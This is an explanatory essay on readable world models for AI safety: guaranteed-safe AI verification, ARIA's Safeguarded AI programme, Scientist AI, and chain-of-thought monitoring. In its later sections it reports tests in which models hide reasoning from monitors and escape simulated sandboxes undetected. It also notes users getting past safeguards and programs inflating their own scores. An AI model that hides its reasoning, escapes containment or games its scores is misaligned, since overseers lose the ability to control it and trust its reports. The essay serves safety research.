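Suppose a search does find an accurate world model, and people can read it. The model is still only one part of an AI system, and a fault in any other part can cause harm. Take a system that keeps a town's water tank filled, using a world model of one line:

```
next_level = level + inflow - demand
```

A sensor measures `level`. A language model wrote the line from past records. A planner chooses `inflow`, and a goal determines how the planner ranks outcomes.

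### What the program shows about the rest of the system

| Part | Its job | What people learn by reading the program |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Measures the water level | Which quantities the system tracks, but not whether it measures them correctly |
| Program writer | Proposes the line of code | What it included, but not why, or what else it considered |
| Program | Predicts the next level | The rule itself |
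| Planner | Chooses the inflow | What the program predicts for each choice, but not how the planner uses the prediction |
| Goal | Ranks the outcomes | Nothing, unless someone states the goal in the program's terms |

If the sensor sticks at 60 when the tank holds 96 units, the program will calculate correctly from a wrong reading. Running the program might reveal the fault even though reading the code won't, because the program will predict a rise after heavy pumping and the sensor will show none. A missing variable is harder to notice. The line leaves out rain, perhaps because the records came from a dry summer, and a reader would find nothing in the code to suggest it.

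How much people can learn about the planner depends on the system's design. PoE-World's planner is a separate search procedure, so people can inspect its code too. In Tycho, a language model chooses the actions and may do so without using the program.

The program reveals least about the goal, because an operator who wants to prevent a flood and a saboteur who wants to cause one could both use the same line of code. But people can use the program's terms to set limits on outcomes, such as "the level must never exceed 100", instead of listing every forbidden pump setting.

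### Checking actions against a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using such limits to control an AI system that may be a black box. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. People therefore don't need to understand how the AI chooses its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable decision-maker, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

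Suppose the tank holds 100 units, and households use between 0 and 3 units an hour. The verifier has to allow for the worst case, in which nobody uses any water, so it approves an action only if

level + inflow ≤ 100

At a level of 96, the test allows an inflow of 4 and rejects 5. If the tank starts at or below 100 and every action passes the test, the level in the model can never exceed 100.

The model gives only a range for how much households will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behavior because they doubt that any model of people could be both readable and highly accurate. The disadvantage is that the range can rule out safe actions, such as an inflow of 7 in an hour when households use 3 units.

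They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

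Dreamer 4's neural model of Minecraft would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues think that language models writing probabilistic programs could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. PoE-World's 4,000 lines wouldn't reach level 3 until experts had audited all of them.

The proof doesn't have to be readable, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm it. But people still have to judge whether the model and the specification are right. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says of verification in general that, as it scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Judging the model and the specification could be the hardest part of the job if people struggle with seven connected clauses, as they did in the Island Game.

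### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

Suppose the tank is open to the sky and holds 98 units. The verifier approves an inflow of 2, rain adds another 2, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that no rain gets in. Something similar has happened with real computers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

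The main objection to their approach is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world, and that the world may be too complex for anyone to build one. They reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This makes the guarantee more realistic but can also make it nearly useless. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per hour, the tank has at least a 97.6% chance of staying safe for a day, but the guaranteed chance for a year is only about 0.02%. The true chance may be much higher, since many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an error rate of about one in 870,000 per hour. By the 3/n rule for replay checks, confirming that rate would take about 300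 years of independent hourly tests without an error, or one year of such tests on 300 similar tanks. This is feasible for standard equipment but not for a national economy.

Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such models can be readable. The AI's knowledge might exist only in a neural network, which is the problem the readable model was supposed to solve.

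Finally, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. But some methods need far fewer assumptions. For example, a valve that shuts when water reaches the brim works whether the water comes from a pump or from rain.

Giving a range for human behavior, as in the tank, also works poorly when almost anything could happen. A person might respond to a chatbot's advice in countless ways, some of them harmful. If the model allows all of these, the verifier will reject nearly everything the chatbot could say. If the model allows only some, someone has to justify excluding the others. "Harm" is also vague, and an AI that optimizes a measurable substitute may find actions that score well on that measure but still cause harm.

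Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if the model's predictions fail. This would catch a problem that developed slowly, such as gradual rainfall, but it wouldn't help if the first sign of a wrong prediction was the disaster itself.

### What ARIA set out to build and what it is building

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed with £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. It began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that ARIA hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would verify that the AI's actions were safe. In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding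 to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would develop such guarantees for safety-critical sectors.

That November, ARIA canceled a planned £18 million award to one organization to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. It moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

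It later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get similar abilities without one. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

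ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The goals are valuable, but they avoid much of the difficulty of world modeling because a program's code already describes exactly what it should do on an ideal computer, and nobody has such a description of a city.

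ARIA's funding for modeling has mostly gone to languages and tools. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams aim to produce a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some work has also focused on particular industries. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, epidemics and climate, but expects that scientific models may need consistency checks instead of proofs of correctness. The initiative ends in late 2027.

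ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that adequate world models are impossible. But the best-funded test of the original idea will now end without having tried it on a general model.

### An AI that explains but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a different use for explicit models. Karwowski and colleagues describe the "Scientist AI" that he and others proposed in 2025 as non-agentic, meaning it would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. Like Ruthenis's world model, it would leave decisions to others. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

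Bengio's approach relies on many theories instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a neural network could learn to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and each theory could be a causal model. Suppose a theory with 90% of the probability says that a pump setting has a 1% chance of flooding the town, and a theory with the other 10% says 40%. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

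A guardrail with a 2% limit would block the action, but would allow it based on the best program alone. Using several programs is safer, but people then have to read more than one to understand the decision.

The method needs a set of theories that includes the dangerous possibilities, and a network that weights them correctly. Exact calculation is usually impossible, though Dalrymple and colleagues think approximations could become practical. They also suggest favoring theories that change little when translated into ordinary language and back. This would make the theories easier to read, but a false theory can meet this criterion as well as a true one.

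Work on this idea continues at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Karwowski and colleagues cite LawZero's 2026 research as related to Scientist AI. In their own work on likelihood hacking, they find that any version that writes its theories as probabilistic programs must prevent those programs from inflating their own scores. Even if the predictor has no goals, the people or AI agents who use its answers still will.

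### Reading an AI's reasoning instead

Many of today's models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives monitors an easier way to look for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, noting that monitors would miss some cases. Written reasoning can reveal a system's plans and goals, which a world model reveals least about.

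The opportunity depends on models needing to write down their reasoning and being unable to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

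The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

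*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't say how often models do this in ordinary use.

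In another test, models were told to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

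These results strengthen the case for finding other ways to oversee AI, but a readable world model can't simply replace written reasoning. It might show that an agent predicts that a pump setting will cause a flood, but not whether the agent is trying to cause it.

### Code an agent runs and notes it writes

Code has one advantage over written reasoning: if a planner gets its predictions by running a program, the program's rules directly affect what the planner does. An agent can ignore a note it has written. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher when it could use more than its visible notes, which suggests that such notes can be incomplete.

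People can test whether a planner relies on the program by changing the program. If someone lowers the tank's capacity in the code from 100 to 80, a planner that relies on the code will stop filling the tank at 80. If it keeps filling to 100, it must be getting its information elsewhere. Schema provides similar evidence, because its score fell when researchers replaced its program with prose. This shows that the program was useful, but the agent may also have relied on other information. The same test works for notes, but a program makes it easier to calculate in advance how the plan should change.

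The program an agent runs is still weak evidence of its motives. The agent could run an accurate simulation for the monitor to see but make its decision on other grounds, or it could use the simulation to plan something harmful. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor missed many escapes even though it could see what the agents did. The evidence may also weaken as models improve, because an agent that can solve a 40-minute math problem without writing anything down may be able to predict how a water tank will behave in the same way, and would have less need for the program.

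The most reliable arrangement is to make the readable program the planner's only source of knowledge about the world. People could then predict the planner's mistakes from errors in the code. But the planner could not use anything the program left out. PoE-World's weak play at Pong, compared with that of a neural network that had far more training, suggests how much this can hurt performance.

### One plant or the whole world

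The work involved is manageable for a single plant or protocol. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating conditions. A US defense research program showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other limited uses, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. In each case, the machine has a limited set of actions, and people can say fairly precisely what must not happen.

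Such work is still expensive. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building verified security components, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page says that a separate team will attack each finished system. But the owner can spread the cost over successive AIs. A good model of a water plant remains useful when a new AI takes over the pumps, so later checks should cost less. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument about their approach in general, but it is strongest where the modeled system changes slowly.

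These uses also need little program induction, because engineers know how pipes and valves work and can write most of the model themselves, perhaps with a language model's help. Learning from data would help most with the uncertain parts, such as how demand varies with the weather, and people could check those parts one at a time.

A readable model could replace neural networks in general only if it covered human behavior, defined harm in almost any situation and stayed up to date. Nobody has built anything close to this. A developer who adopted such a model early would also have to pay for the checks and forgo every useful action the verifier wrongly rejected, which competitors would not. Laws could change those incentives, but Ammann no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers.

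Time is also short. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the work of writing models and proofs, with small trusted checkers to catch their mistakes. These checkers can verify proofs but can't detect whether an agent left a relevant factor, such as rain, out of the model. Ammann's open questions therefore include whether people should assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
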